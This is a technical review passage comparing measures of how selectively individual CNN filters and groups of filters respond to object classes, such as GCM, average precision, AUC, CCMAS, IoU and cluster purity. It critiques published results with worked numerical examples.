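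The mean also depends on box size, which can almost double it under the exponential model described earlier. A filter's GCM could therefore be roughly half as large for a class with large boxes as for a class with small ones, even if *Q* is the same.

The division is sensible in one respect, because it penalises filters that barely respond to anything. Such a filter might separate two groups of tiny values perfectly while contributing almost nothing to the detector. Requiring a minimum response, again adjusted for the next layer's weights, would exclude these filters without changing the order of the others.

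### Comparing layers and networks

The layer averages make it hard to compare scores between networks. Suppose two networks have the same mean responses, but every filter in the second has half the decision error of its counterpart in the first. The second network's average *Q* is also half as large, so each filter has the same GCM as its counterpart, even though it separates classes much better.

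A filter's score can also change when other filters in its layer change. If some filters became worse at separating classes while their mean responses stayed the same, the average *Q* would rise and every unchanged filter would get a lower, apparently better GCM. *Q* has neither problem because it uses only the filter's own responses. Xu and colleagues compared CaffeNet and VGG_M_1024 class by class using their group score, which does not divide by layer averages.

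### Is the GCM more thorough than average precision?

Xu and colleagues argue that the GCM is "more thorough" than the average precision that Agrawal and colleagues computed for each filter, because it models the statistics underlying a filter's responses, whereas average precision only tests the filter on a dataset.

This contrast is weak because the means and standard deviations in the GCM also come from a dataset, and a different set of photographs would give different values. The GCM keeps only four numbers for each filter and class, while average precision uses the position of every region in the ranking. Two filters with the same means and standard deviations always have the same *Q*, even if one ranks nearly all dogs first and the other mixes them with horses. Average precision would distinguish them. Average precision also stays the same when a filter is rescaled, since doubling every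 response leaves their order unchanged.

A fitted curve can help when examples are scarce. With 50 sheep in the test set, counting can only give miss rates in steps of 2%, whereas a Gaussian fit can estimate a miss rate of 0.5%. But that estimate relies on the far end of the curve, where a poor fit distorts it most. *Q* also doesn't change with the frequency of the class, whereas average precision does. This justifies reporting *Q* alongside average precision, but it doesn't justify preferring the GCM, and Xu and colleagues don't show how the two methods rank the same filters.

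### The published scores

To illustrate the GCM, Xu and colleagues plotted the decision error and mean response of all 256 conv5 filters in a CaffeNet trained for 40,000 steps as part of Fast R-CNN. The class in this chart is "person", according to a later caption. They report that only three filters had both a low error and a high mean, and that the GCM "successfully picks them out".

| Filter | GCM |
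|---|---|
| 132 | 0.05 |
| 178 | 0.9 |
| 205 | 0.17 |

Filter 178's score of 0.9 doesn't fit that account. A filter with average error and an average mean scores 1. A filter with a below-average error and an above-average mean scores below 1, but it would score 0.9 only if both were close to average. If filter 178's error were half the average, its mean would have to be 56% of the average, which contradicts the claim that its mean is high. The score may be a misprint for 0.09, which would place it between the other two, but the article doesn't include enough information to check.

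The caption also attributes the selection of these filters to their low decision errors, not to their GCM scores. Xu and colleagues set no cut-off below which a filter counts as grandmother-cell-like. The other two scores are hard to interpret without *Q*. With the layer averages from the worked example, a GCM of 0.05 could belong to a filter with a mean of 12 and a *Q* of 0.075 or to one with a mean of 60 and a *Q* of 0.375, and the second filter makes five times as many errors.

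## Scores from ranked and averaged responses

The GCM summarises a filter's responses by two means and two standard deviations. Other researchers have ranked all the regions by response and checked where those from the class fall, or compared mean responses. These scores can give sharply conflicting results for the same filter. Much of the conflict arises because only some of the scores depend on the class share, the fraction of test regions that belong to the class.

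### Average precision

To find a filter's average precision (AP) for dogs, a program sorts all regions by the filter's response, highest first, and works down the list. After *k* regions, the precision *P*ₖ is the share of those *k* regions that are dogs, and the recall *R*ₖ is the share of all dogs found so far. Then

AP = Σₖ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ.

Recall rises only when the next region in the ranking is a dog, so average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the dogs' ranks. If the test set's three dogs rank first, second and fourth, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. A filter that ranks every dog above all other regions scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the fraction of regions that are dogs.

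Average precision (AP) can distinguish two cat filters that have the same top ten images. With 300 cats among 10,000 regions, a filter that ranks all the cats first has an AP of 1, while one that ranks ten cats first and scatters the other 290 at random among the remaining regions has an AP of about 0.07.

Agrawal and colleagues computed the AP of every conv5 filter for every PASCAL class, then sorted the filters by AP within each class. If a class has a grandmother-cell-like filter, that filter should come first in the class's list. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) also ranks units in language models by AP, using sentences instead of image regions.

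When responses are rectified, all regions at zero tie for last place, so AP can depend on the order in which the program lists them.

The class share matters more. At any threshold,

precision = (share × recall) / (share × recall + (1 − share) × false-positive rate).

The example filter, with means of 12 and 4 and a threshold of 8, has a recall of 84.1% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. If dogs make up 3% of the regions, its precision is 22%. If a class with the same responses made up 38% of the regions, the precision would be 85%. The filter separates its class equally well in both cases, but AP rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

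An AP of 0.5 is therefore much more impressive for a rare class than for one where a random ranking would already score 0.38. To compare classes, an experimenter could weight the regions so that every class has the same share. Agrawal and colleagues instead plotted a random filter's precision-recall curve beside the real ones, which at least shows the baseline.

### AUC and informedness

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the class share. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher response than a randomly chosen region of another class, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. For two Gaussian distributions,

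AUC = Φ((*m*₀ − *m*₁) / √(*σ*₀² + *σ*₁²)),

which for the example filter is Φ(8/5) = 0.945. A filter that fires on everything except people would have an AUC near 0 for people, so an experimenter who looks at both ends of the scale would notice it.

Maximum informedness is also independent of the class share, but it describes the filter at one threshold, whereas AUC averages over all thresholds. The two scores can rank filters in opposite orders, as with the example filter and the filter with standard deviations of 6 and 1.

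| | Deviations 4 and 3, class share 3% | Deviations 4 and 3, class share 38% | Deviations 6 and 1, class share 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.91 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Precision at threshold 8 | 0.22 | 0.85 | over 0.99 |
| AP | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The filter in the last column responds to about 9% of dogs less strongly than to an average region of another class. Ranking those dogs so low reduces its AUC. AP and informedness depend less on those dogs than on how cleanly the filter separates the rest. They measure more directly than AUC whether one threshold on one filter can recognise dogs.

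### The top of the ranking

Precision is easiest to measure when people judge only a few images. According to Gale and colleagues, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) took the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked raters what was in the patches that caused the activation. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit's precision was 50/60, or 0.83. Any unit above 0.75 counted as an object detector.

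The example filter would easily qualify. With 300 dogs among 10,000 regions, about 59 of its top 60 would be dogs. But looking only at those 60 images would not reveal that the cut-off misses four-fifths of the dogs, or that most of the regions that pass the lower threshold of 8 are not dogs.

The score also depends on how many test images the class has. A class with 50 images cannot score above 0.83, while a class with 1,200 can score 1 even if the unit does not respond to 95% of them.

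Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that neurons which recur across independently trained models become more selective as the models grow. They illustrate these neurons with the inputs that activate them most, which would be weak evidence on its own. They also used the neurons' activations to pick out one domain of computer code from other data nearly as accurately as true labels would, which is a harder test because it also penalises errors further down the ranking.

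Recall at perfect precision, a stricter score that also uses only the top of the list, is the share of the class's regions that rank above every region of any other class. A value of 1 means that the two groups of responses don't overlap. Gale and colleagues call this localist selectivity and treat it as the mark of a grandmother cell.

One unusual or mislabelled image can reduce recall at perfect precision to zero. The score also falls as the test set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an extreme response to the wrong class. For the example filter, it would typically be about 20% with 9,700 regions of other classes, and about 5% with a hundred times as many. Gale and colleagues therefore also report recall at 95% precision, which tolerates a few errors.

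### Label entropy

Agrawal and colleagues used another score to compare whole layers of the network. Entropy measures how evenly a set of items is spread over categories. For a threshold *τ*, they take all responses of at least *τ*, find the share *p*(*c*) that belongs to each class *c*, and compute

*H*(*τ*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*).

The entropy is 0 if only dogs exceed the threshold and 4.32 bits if twenty classes exceed it equally often. The filter's score is the area under the curve of *H* against *τ*, and a low score means high selectivity.

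The example filter's entropy falls steeply as the threshold rises. With dogs at 3% and the other nineteen classes equally common and equally active, it is 4.07 bits at a threshold of 8, 1.56 bits at 12 and 0.08 bits at 16.

Agrawal and colleagues defined three versions of the score. The main one counts each of the 36 cells in a region as a separate response with the region's label. The second adds up response strengths instead of counting labels, and the third uses one pooled response per region. To score a layer, they sorted its filters from most to least selective and averaged the areas of the first *k*.

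Entropy does not require the experimenter to name a class in advance, which suits a comparison of layers. For judging a single filter it has several faults:

- It contains no recall. A filter that fires on a tenth of all dogs and nothing else has an entropy of 0.
- It favours filters for common classes. If people make up 38% of regions and nineteen other classes share the rest equally, a filter that fires at random has an entropy of 3.59 bits. A filter that fires on everything except people has 4.25 bits, so it looks less selective than the random one.
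- The area depends on the spacing of the thresholds, which the definition leaves open. With raw response values, doubling a filter's output doubles the area. With thresholds spread evenly up to the filter's maximum, one freak response of 100 in a filter that otherwise stays below 10 would make the entropy 0 over 90% of the range.

Placing the thresholds at fixed ranks, such as the top 1% and top 2% of responses, would remove the last fault. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) goes further in an entropy score for neurons in a vision-language model. It gives every class equal weight, divides the responses into bins, and weights each bin by the number of responses in it. The score's sign shows whether the neuron's pattern favours the target class.

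### Scores built on averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience. They find the class with the highest mean response, *μ*_max, and compare it with the mean response to all other classes, *μ*_−max:

selectivity index = (*μ*_max − *μ*_−max) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_−max).

For responses that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. The example filter scores (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5. An index of 0.5 means the preferred class has three times the mean of the rest, and 0.9 means nineteen times. Unlike the GCM, the index doesn't change when a filter's weights double.

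Morcos and colleagues average each feature map before they apply the formula, whereas a pooled response keeps only the maximum. If a filter responds to a dog with 3.2 in one cell and to a sheep with 0.8 in four cells, the two averages are equal and the index is 0. With maxima, the index is (3.2 − 0.8)/(3.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. Indices from the two procedures are therefore not comparable.

Gale and colleagues use Morcos and colleagues' formula under the name class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), taking the second mean over all images outside the class. Morcos and colleagues' wording can also be read as an average of the other classes' means, which gives a different result when the classes differ in size. For a filter with a mean activation of 12 on dogs (3% of regions), 10 on people (38%) and 0 on eighteen other classes, averaging the other classes' means gives an index of 0.92,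 while averaging over all non-dog regions gives 0.51.

The more serious fault is that the index ignores the spread of responses. Gale and colleagues constructed examples with ten classes of 100 images each. A unit that responds to only one image has a CCMAS of 1, the same as a perfect grandmother cell. A unit that responds strongly to every image, but slightly more strongly to one class, has a CCMAS of 0.06, even though every image in that class outranks all the others.

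In another of its scores, *FearCaut-Qwen* accounts for spread by dividing the difference between the means by a pooled standard deviation. The result, Cohen's *d*, is closely related to *d*′. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the class, and found similar results.

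Malakhova (2018), in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, takes the maximum of each feature map, as Xu and colleagues do, and rescales each filter's maxima to run from 0 to 1. Category selectivity is the sum of a filter's rescaled maxima over the images of one class, divided by their sum over all images.

Category selectivity can be computed for classes of unequal size, as Malakhova writes, but the result depends heavily on the class share because a larger class contributes more terms to the sum. If the example filter's lowest response is 0, its category selectivity is 0.08 for a class share of 3% and 0.65 for a share of 38%. A filter with no preference has a score equal to the class share.

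The threshold in Malakhova's demonstration is also hard to reconcile with the formula. The test images came from four categories (faces, objects that look like faces, cars and dogs), and a filter counted as selective at 0.01. With four equal categories, a filter with no preference scores 0.25 for each. A filter would score below 0.01 only for a category it almost completely ignored.

### Overlap with labelled pixels

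Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the position of a filter's response, which pooling discards. According to Gale and colleagues, its test collection has 60,000 images in which annotators marked the pixels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The program measures the overlap between the area where a filter is active and the area that shows a concept, using intersection over union (IoU). A filter with an IoU above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept.

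That cut-off is low. If the filter and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to meet it, since 77/1,923 is 0.04. The filter could then miss 92% of the concept's pixels, and 92% of the pixels where it is active could show something else.

Gale and colleagues checked 49 supposed bus detectors from three networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Among each unit's 100 most activating images, at most 58 showed buses, and for some units none did. So most of these units are poor bus detectors, though at least some are selective for buses. The unit with the highest IoU in one network had a mean response of 132 to buses and 16 to other images, and 45 of its top 100 images showed buses, compared with an average of 0.3 expected in 100 photographs chosen at random.

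### One AlexNet unit under several scores

Gale and colleagues made the fullest comparison of these scores on a single network. They recorded the responses of 233 of the 256 conv5 filters, and of 2,738 fc6 units and 2,239 fc7 units in the two fully connected layers, to 721,536 correctly classified photographs. They found no unit in these layers that separated a class perfectly. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies.

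The sample included only photographs that the network had classified correctly, which should have made perfect separation easier to find. However, the classes were narrow. ImageNet treats each breed of dog as a separate class, so a filter that fired on all dogs and nothing else would fail the test for every breed. The result rules out grandmother cells for the ImageNet classes in this sample, but not for broader classes such as PASCAL's "dog".

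Other scores gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, and 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. The two scores often ranked different units highest. The conv5 filter with the highest CCMAS, 0.75, had a top-100 precision of only 0.05, while the filter with the highest precision, 0.77, had a CCMAS of 0.55. Across units, precision and CCMAS had a correlation of 0.38, and neither correlated above 0.15 with maximum informedness.

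CCMAS was also poor at identifying a single preferred class. In conv5, filters had a mean score of 0.491 for their highest-scoring class and 0.464 for their second highest. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most. When a unit does not activate for most images, its average activation outside any given class is close to zero, so several unrelated classes can have high scores at once.

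Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate conv5 filter 183. Everyone who viewed them saw dogs, and the photograph that activated the filter most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

Unit 1199 in fc6, the butterfly unit that gave no response to most photographs, shows how far the scores can diverge.

| Score for Monarch butterflies | Unit 1199 |
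|---|---|
| Precision among the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Recall at the top-60 cut-off | 0.05 |

Fifty-nine of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly show Monarch butterflies, so the unit counts as a Monarch detector under the 0.75 criterion. But the test set contains 1,241 Monarch images, and a cut-off at 60 images misses 95% of them.

Gale and colleagues add that more than 99% of the images above the unit's best threshold are false alarms. This is the share of images above the threshold that lie outside the class, or 1 minus precision. The article calls this a "false alarm rate", but its methods section defines that term as the share of images outside the class that exceed the threshold, which is the false-positive rate.

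The difference is very large here because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. An informedness of 0.82 could come from a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 10%. About 1,140 Monarchs and 72,000 other images would then score above the threshold, so about 98% of the images above it would be false alarms.

"More than 99%" is slightly too high for unit 1199, as it was for the unit that reached an informedness of 0.91. For unit 1199, the maximum consistent with its other figures is 98.7%.

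With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the same threshold would give a precision of 90%. In Gale and colleagues' collection, even if a unit responded above threshold to every Monarch and only 1% of other images, 85% of the images above threshold would be false alarms. Their figure mainly reflects how rare Monarchs are in the collection, so it isn't evidence that the unit is poor at separating them. The unit's informedness of 0.82 suggests that it separates Monarchs rather well.

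### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by changing the labels for the concept that best describes each unit. One test removed half of the concept's labels at random, so that half the dogs, for example, no longer counted as dogs. The other added the label to random images that lacked it until the concept was twice as common. A sound score should fall in both tests, and they required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

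Their names for the scores can be misleading. Their "Recall" is the precision of a unit's most activating images, and their "Inverse AUC" and "Inverse AUPRC" are the usual AUC and AP of a filter. They treat the label as a prediction of the unit's response, whereas Agrawal and colleagues treat the response as a prediction of the label, which swaps precision and recall. The table uses the usual names and gives the percentage of real vision and language units whose score fell.

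| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of top images | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Informedness, rescaled to 0–1 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Difference between means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| AP | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Correlation of response and label | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Adding labels can never lower the precision of the top images, because it can only increase the number that count as correct. This kind of score therefore can't distinguish a dog filter from an animal filter.

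AUC and informedness fail instead because the concept is rare. If a class makes up 0.1% of images and loses half its labels, the unlabelled half become false positives for a perfect filter. These are only 0.05% of the images without the label, so informedness falls from 1 to 0.9995. With a class share of 3%, it would fall to 0.985. In simulations with perfect units, Oikarinen and colleagues found that both scores passed at a share of 1% and failed at 0.1%. This is therefore a stronger objection to using the scores on ImageNet's thousand classes than on PASCAL's twenty.

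The choice of score also depends on the purpose of the test. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to know which description fits a given unit, which requires a score that distinguishes "dog" from "half of all dogs". Someone who wants to know how well a filter separates a fixed class may prefer a score that ignores how common the class is. AUC and informedness are still useful for this if they are reported with precision or AP.

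AP passed both tests on real units and failed only in simulation, when the concept covered about half the images. It did less well when Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with known functions, such as those in a network's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AP reached 0.69, AUC 0.76 and correlation 0.88. One possible reason is that AP gives common concepts a higher baseline score, which matters when a program compares concepts of different frequency. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that final-layer units may differ from hidden ones.

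Correlation also depends on the class share. For the example filter, it rises from 0.41 at a share of 3% to 0.75 at 38%. No single number in the table measures both how well a filter separates a class and how useful it would be on a particular mixture of images.

Sampling error adds a further complication. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can lie from its true value. For AUC, with *n* independent images and a class share *ρ*, the error exceeds

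√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)*n*))

with a probability of at most *δ*. For 13,000 regions, about the number of boxes in the PASCAL 2007 training images, and *δ* = 5%, this gives 0.07 for a class share of 3% and 0.02 for 38%. If the experimenter tries all twenty classes and keeps the best, the limit for a share of 3% rises to 0.09. These are worst-case limits and typical errors are smaller, but boxes from the same photograph are not independent, which works in the other direction.

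The sampling error in precision depends on how many images lie above the threshold. With 60 images the limit on that error is 0.18, and even the ordinary approximation for a proportion gives a margin of about 0.1 around the lamp unit's 0.83. That margin includes the 0.75 cut-off, so another sample of photographs could have put the same unit below it.

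## Scoring small groups of filters

The scores so far measure each filter separately, so they miss classes that the network identifies by combining filters. In the earlier example, two filters identify cats only when their outputs are added. Xu and colleagues proposed the cluster purity measure (CPM) to score several filters together.

### The cluster purity measure

To choose a group of filters, Xu and colleagues use the GCM to rank a layer's filters by how well each one separates the class on its own. They then score some of the best filters as a group. With *n* filters, each region has *n* pooled responses, which are its coordinates in an *n*-dimensional space. For two filters, each region is a point on a two-dimensional plot.

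The next step is to find a reference point *P*, whose coordinate on each axis is the highest response of that filter. These maxima may come from different regions, so *P* needn't match any real region. The program then finds the *K* regions closest to *P* and counts how many of them, *N*_c, belong to the target class:

CPM = *N*_c / *K*.

Xu and colleagues use *K* = 200, which they say they chose empirically. They treat filters as on/off switches, so they expect an object that activates the whole group to lie near *P*, where all the responses are high.

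Suppose that filter A responds to car tails and filter B to car windows, and that *K* = 3.

| Region | Filter A | Filter B | Distance from *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 9 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Car 2 | 7 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Car 3 | 6 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Bus | 8 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Bird | 8 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Train | 1 | 8 | 8.1 |

*P* is at (9, 9). Only the cars activate both filters strongly, so the three regions closest to *P* are all cars and the pair has a CPM of 1. Filter A alone scores 1/3, because the bus and the bird come directly after car 1 in its ranking. Filter B alone scores 2/3, because it ranks the train above car 3.

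The article doesn't specify which distance to use; the example uses straight-line distance. It also doesn't specify whether the maxima come from all regions or only from those of the target class, but both readings give (9, 9) here.

### The car group

The main example in Xu and colleagues' article is a group of three conv5 filters in CaffeNet that respond to the tail, window and head of a car.

| Filters | CPM for "car" | Cars among the 200 closest regions |
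|---|---|---|
| 188 (tail) | 0.54 | 108 |
| 188 and 212 (window) | 0.86 | 172 |
| 188, 212 and 172 (head) | 0.90 | 180 |

(A figure caption gives 0.87 for the pair, a difference of two regions.)

For a single filter, *P* is its highest response, so the regions closest to *P* are those with the highest responses. Filter 188's score of 0.54 is therefore its precision among its top 200 regions, the same kind of score as the top-60 precision described earlier. Ninety-two of those 200 regions do not show a car. Xu and colleagues report that each of the three filters confuses cars with other classes, such as birds and buses.

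Adding the window filter removes about two-thirds of those errors, and adding the head filter changes the count by eight regions. The usual margin of error for 180 out of 200 is about 0.04, or eight regions, so the head filter's contribution is uncertain, while the window filter's is too large to attribute to chance.

### Weaknesses of the measure

A group that responds at random has a CPM equal to the class's share of the regions. If cars make up 10% of the regions, chance is 0.10, and the car group scores far above it. For people, who make up 38%, chance is 0.38. The number of regions also limits the maximum score, so a class with 150 test regions can't score above 0.75. The chance level and maximum score are the same for two networks tested on the same class and regions, but they usually differ between classes.

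Like top-60 precision, CPM leaves out most members of a common class. If the test set held 1,000 cars, 820 could lie anywhere outside the closest 200 regions without affecting the car group's score.

The position of *P* depends on the most extreme response of each filter. Suppose we add one boat to the example, with a response of 30 from filter A and 0 from filter B. If the maxima come from all regions, *P* moves to (30, 9). The three regions closest to *P* are now the boat, car 1 and car 2, and car 3 is farther away than the bus and the bird. If the maxima come only from cars, the boat doesn't move *P*, but an equally unusual car would. A high percentile, such as the response that 1% of regions exceed, would be a more stable coordinate.

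The distance also gives more weight to filters with large responses. Its square is the sum over the filters of (*P*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ)², where *x*ⱼ is the region's response from filter *j*, so multiplying a filter's output by 10 multiplies its term by 100. In the example, rescaling filter A this way moves *P* to (90, 9), and the closest regions become car 1, the bus and the bird. CPM falls from 1 to 1/3, the score of filter A alone. As with the GCM, this rescaling needn't change the detector's output. Dividing each filter's responses by their standard deviation before measuring distances would solve this problem.

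A network can also recognise a class by the absence of a response. Suppose one filter responds to wheels and another to engines, with responses of (8, 0) for bicycles, (8, 7) for motorbikes and (0, 0) for sofas. Subtracting the engine response from the wheel response gives 8, 1 and 0, which separates bicycles perfectly. But if the maxima come from all regions, *P* is at (8, 7), where the motorbikes are. If there are at least 200 motorbikes, the pair's CPM for bicycles is 0. Taking the maxima from bicycles alone works only if no bicycle region has a strong engine response. One bicycle parked in front of a motorbike could move *P* back to (8, 7).

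Xu and colleagues argue that a group of part filters handles occlusion (when something hides part of the object) better than a single class-specific filter, because some parts usually remain visible. That's plausible for a classifier that adds up evidence, but CPM doesn't measure this. In the example, a car with a visible tail and hidden windows might give (9, 0), which is 9.0 from *P* and farther away than the bus or the train. CPM therefore mostly reflects objects that show every part at once, and adding a filter for a part that is often out of view can lower the score.

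CaffeNet's 256 conv5 filters form about 2.8 million groups of three, so Xu and colleagues had good reason to narrow the search by scoring filters individually first. However, that step tends to exclude filters that help only in combination, such as an engine filter, which would rank near the bottom for bicycles.

### Counting the filters that a classifier needs

Agrawal and colleagues had already used a method that takes absent responses into account. For each PASCAL class, they trained a linear classifier on the pooled responses of all 256 conv5 filters to ground-truth boxes. The classifier gives each filter a weight, which is negative if the filter's response counts against the class. They ranked the filters by the absolute value of their weights and trained a new classifier on only the top *k*. They then found the smallest *k* that reached 50% or 90% of the AP achieved with all 256.

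| Class | 50%, before fine-tuning | 50%, after | 90%, before | 90%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Motorbike | 3 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Boat | 15 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |

After fine-tuning, one filter is enough to reach half of full performance for people and bicycles, while sheep require 15 filters. Reaching 90% takes 10 filters for people and 80 for birds, boats, sofas and dining tables. The median over all twenty classes is 35, down from 40 before fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that conv5 has grandmother-cell-like filters for only a few classes and is otherwise a distributed code.

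The counts are approximate because Agrawal and colleagues tried only certain values of *k*. They tested 50 and then 80, so a count of 80 could be any number from 51 to 80. Likewise, the count of 15 for sheep could be any number from 11 to 15.

The result for people is also less impressive than the result for bicycles. A random ranking already scores an AP of about 0.38 for people, and half of even a perfect AP is only 0.5, so one mediocre person filter could reach that threshold. Bicycles are much rarer, so a single filter has to be far better than chance to reach half of a good AP.

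Ranking filters by weight can also make a class look more distributed than it is. If two filters respond almost identically, the classifier tends to divide the weight between them, so both rank lower even though either alone would be enough. A filter with large responses also ranks lower, because a small weight gives it the same effect, whereas scale has the opposite influence on CPM. The counts are therefore upper limits, and a better choice of filters might reach 90% with fewer.

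Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test on the fully connected layer fc7, which has 4,096 units. After fine-tuning, a single unit reached half of full performance for 18 of the 20 classes, and the median number of units needed to reach 90% was between 7 and 8. Before fine-tuning, that median was 36. So class information becomes concentrated in a few units mainly after conv5, and mostly because of training on the PASCAL classes.

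### Do different classes use different filters?

To measure how far classes share filters, Agrawal and colleagues took the 50 highest-ranked filters for each class and calculated the fraction each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 from 256 filters would share about ten, a fraction of 0.195. The researchers found little overlap, though related classes were more likely to share filters, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code.

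The evidence is weaker than it seems. Twenty lists of 50 filters contain 1,000 entries, so each of the 256 filters appears in almost four lists on average. Even if the entries were spread as evenly as possible, two classes would overlap by 0.154 on average. Lists chosen at random would overlap only slightly more, so "little overlap" was almost inevitable unless classes shared filters more often than chance.

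Little overlap also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of code, because a network with a separate set of dedicated filters for each class would have little overlap. The counts of filters needed per class are better evidence of a distributed code. The lists ignore signs, so an engine filter could appear in the top 50 for both motorbikes and bicycles while counting for one and against the other.

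### Clusters of whole response patterns

A group can also include every filter in a layer. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used such groups to look for object parts such as wheels and windscreens. They ran VGG-16, a deeper network than CaffeNet, on pictures of one kind of vehicle at a time. Each position in a layer gave a vector with one response per filter. They scaled every vector to length 1 and clustered the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest cluster average. To detect a part, they measured how far a new vector was from a cluster's average.

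For each part, they compared the best cluster with the best single filter, by AP.

| Test | Best single filter | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Seven car keypoints | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 35 car parts | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 17 aeroplane parts | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 13 bicycle parts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A classifier trained with labels reached 0.58 on the car keypoints, so the clusters recovered only part of the information in the layer. The car clusters had an advantage over the filters because Wang and colleagues fitted them to pictures of cars, whereas the filters came from a network trained on 1,000 categories. But the filters had more chances to score well, since the experiment chose the best of 512 filters and the best of only 176 car clusters.

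A cluster average avoids two of CPM's faults. It is a typical point rather than an extreme one, so a single odd region hardly changes it. It also reflects low responses, so a cluster of bicycles at (8, 0) would be far from motorbikes at (8, 7).

Wang and colleagues found that scaling the vectors to length 1 was crucial for clusters but made little difference for single filters. They suggest that the pattern of responses carries the visual information, and the overall strength does not. Responses of (8, 6) and (4, 3) have the same pattern, and after scaling they become the same point. In CPM, the weaker region would simply be farther from *P*. (Scaling each region's vector is a different step from scaling each filter, so it wouldn't fully correct for one filter with unusually large outputs.)

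Some clusters detected the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks under trains. Many others matched an object from only one viewpoint. When Wang and colleagues tested car keypoints separately for each viewpoint, scores rose to 0.67 for the best clusters and 0.58 for the best single filters. A filter can therefore score poorly overall because it detects an object from only one viewpoint.

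### Learned weights for many concepts

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) applied learned weights to the labelled dataset that Network Dissection uses. For each concept, they trained weights over all the filters in a layer and compared the weighted combination with the best single filter on held-out images.

In the classification task, the program averages each filter's feature map and uses a weighted sum of the averages to decide whether the concept appears in the image. In the segmentation task, it marks the pixels that belong to the concept. A filter counts as "on" at a position if its response there is in its own top 0.5%, and the program adds up the weights of the filters that are on. Because each threshold comes from the filter's own responses, multiplying a filter's output by 10 has no effect on segmentation.

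On average, the learned combinations did better than the best single filters on both tasks. In AlexNet's conv5, they matched or beat the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts in classification and 75.7% in segmentation. In principle a combination can never do worse, since it could put all its weight on the best filter. Fong and Vedaldi attribute many of the failures to overfitting, in which the weights fit quirks of a few training images. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples.

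Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the top filters by weight and retraining, as Agrawal and colleagues had done. Classification stopped improving at about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Segmentation peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the 16-filter version as a baseline alongside the full set of weights and single filters.

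Fong and Vedaldi trained and tested segmentation of each concept only on images that contain it, so a group of filters that also marked dog-shaped areas in images without dogs would not score lower. The classification task includes images without the concept, and it needed more filters.

The weights also provide a better way to compare classes than lists of 50 filters, because the comparison uses the sign and size of every weight. Fong and Vedaldi treat each concept's weights as a direction and measure the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In segmentation, "dog" has a cosine of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse".

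Single-filter scores still predict fairly well which filters a combination will use. For 82% of concepts in conv5, a filter's own segmentation score correlated statistically significantly with its learned weight. This partly supports Xu and colleagues' practice of choosing a group from the best individual filters. However, Fong and Vedaldi replaced negative weights with zero before computing the correlation, so it doesn't help identify filters that count against a class.

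### Sparse probes in language models

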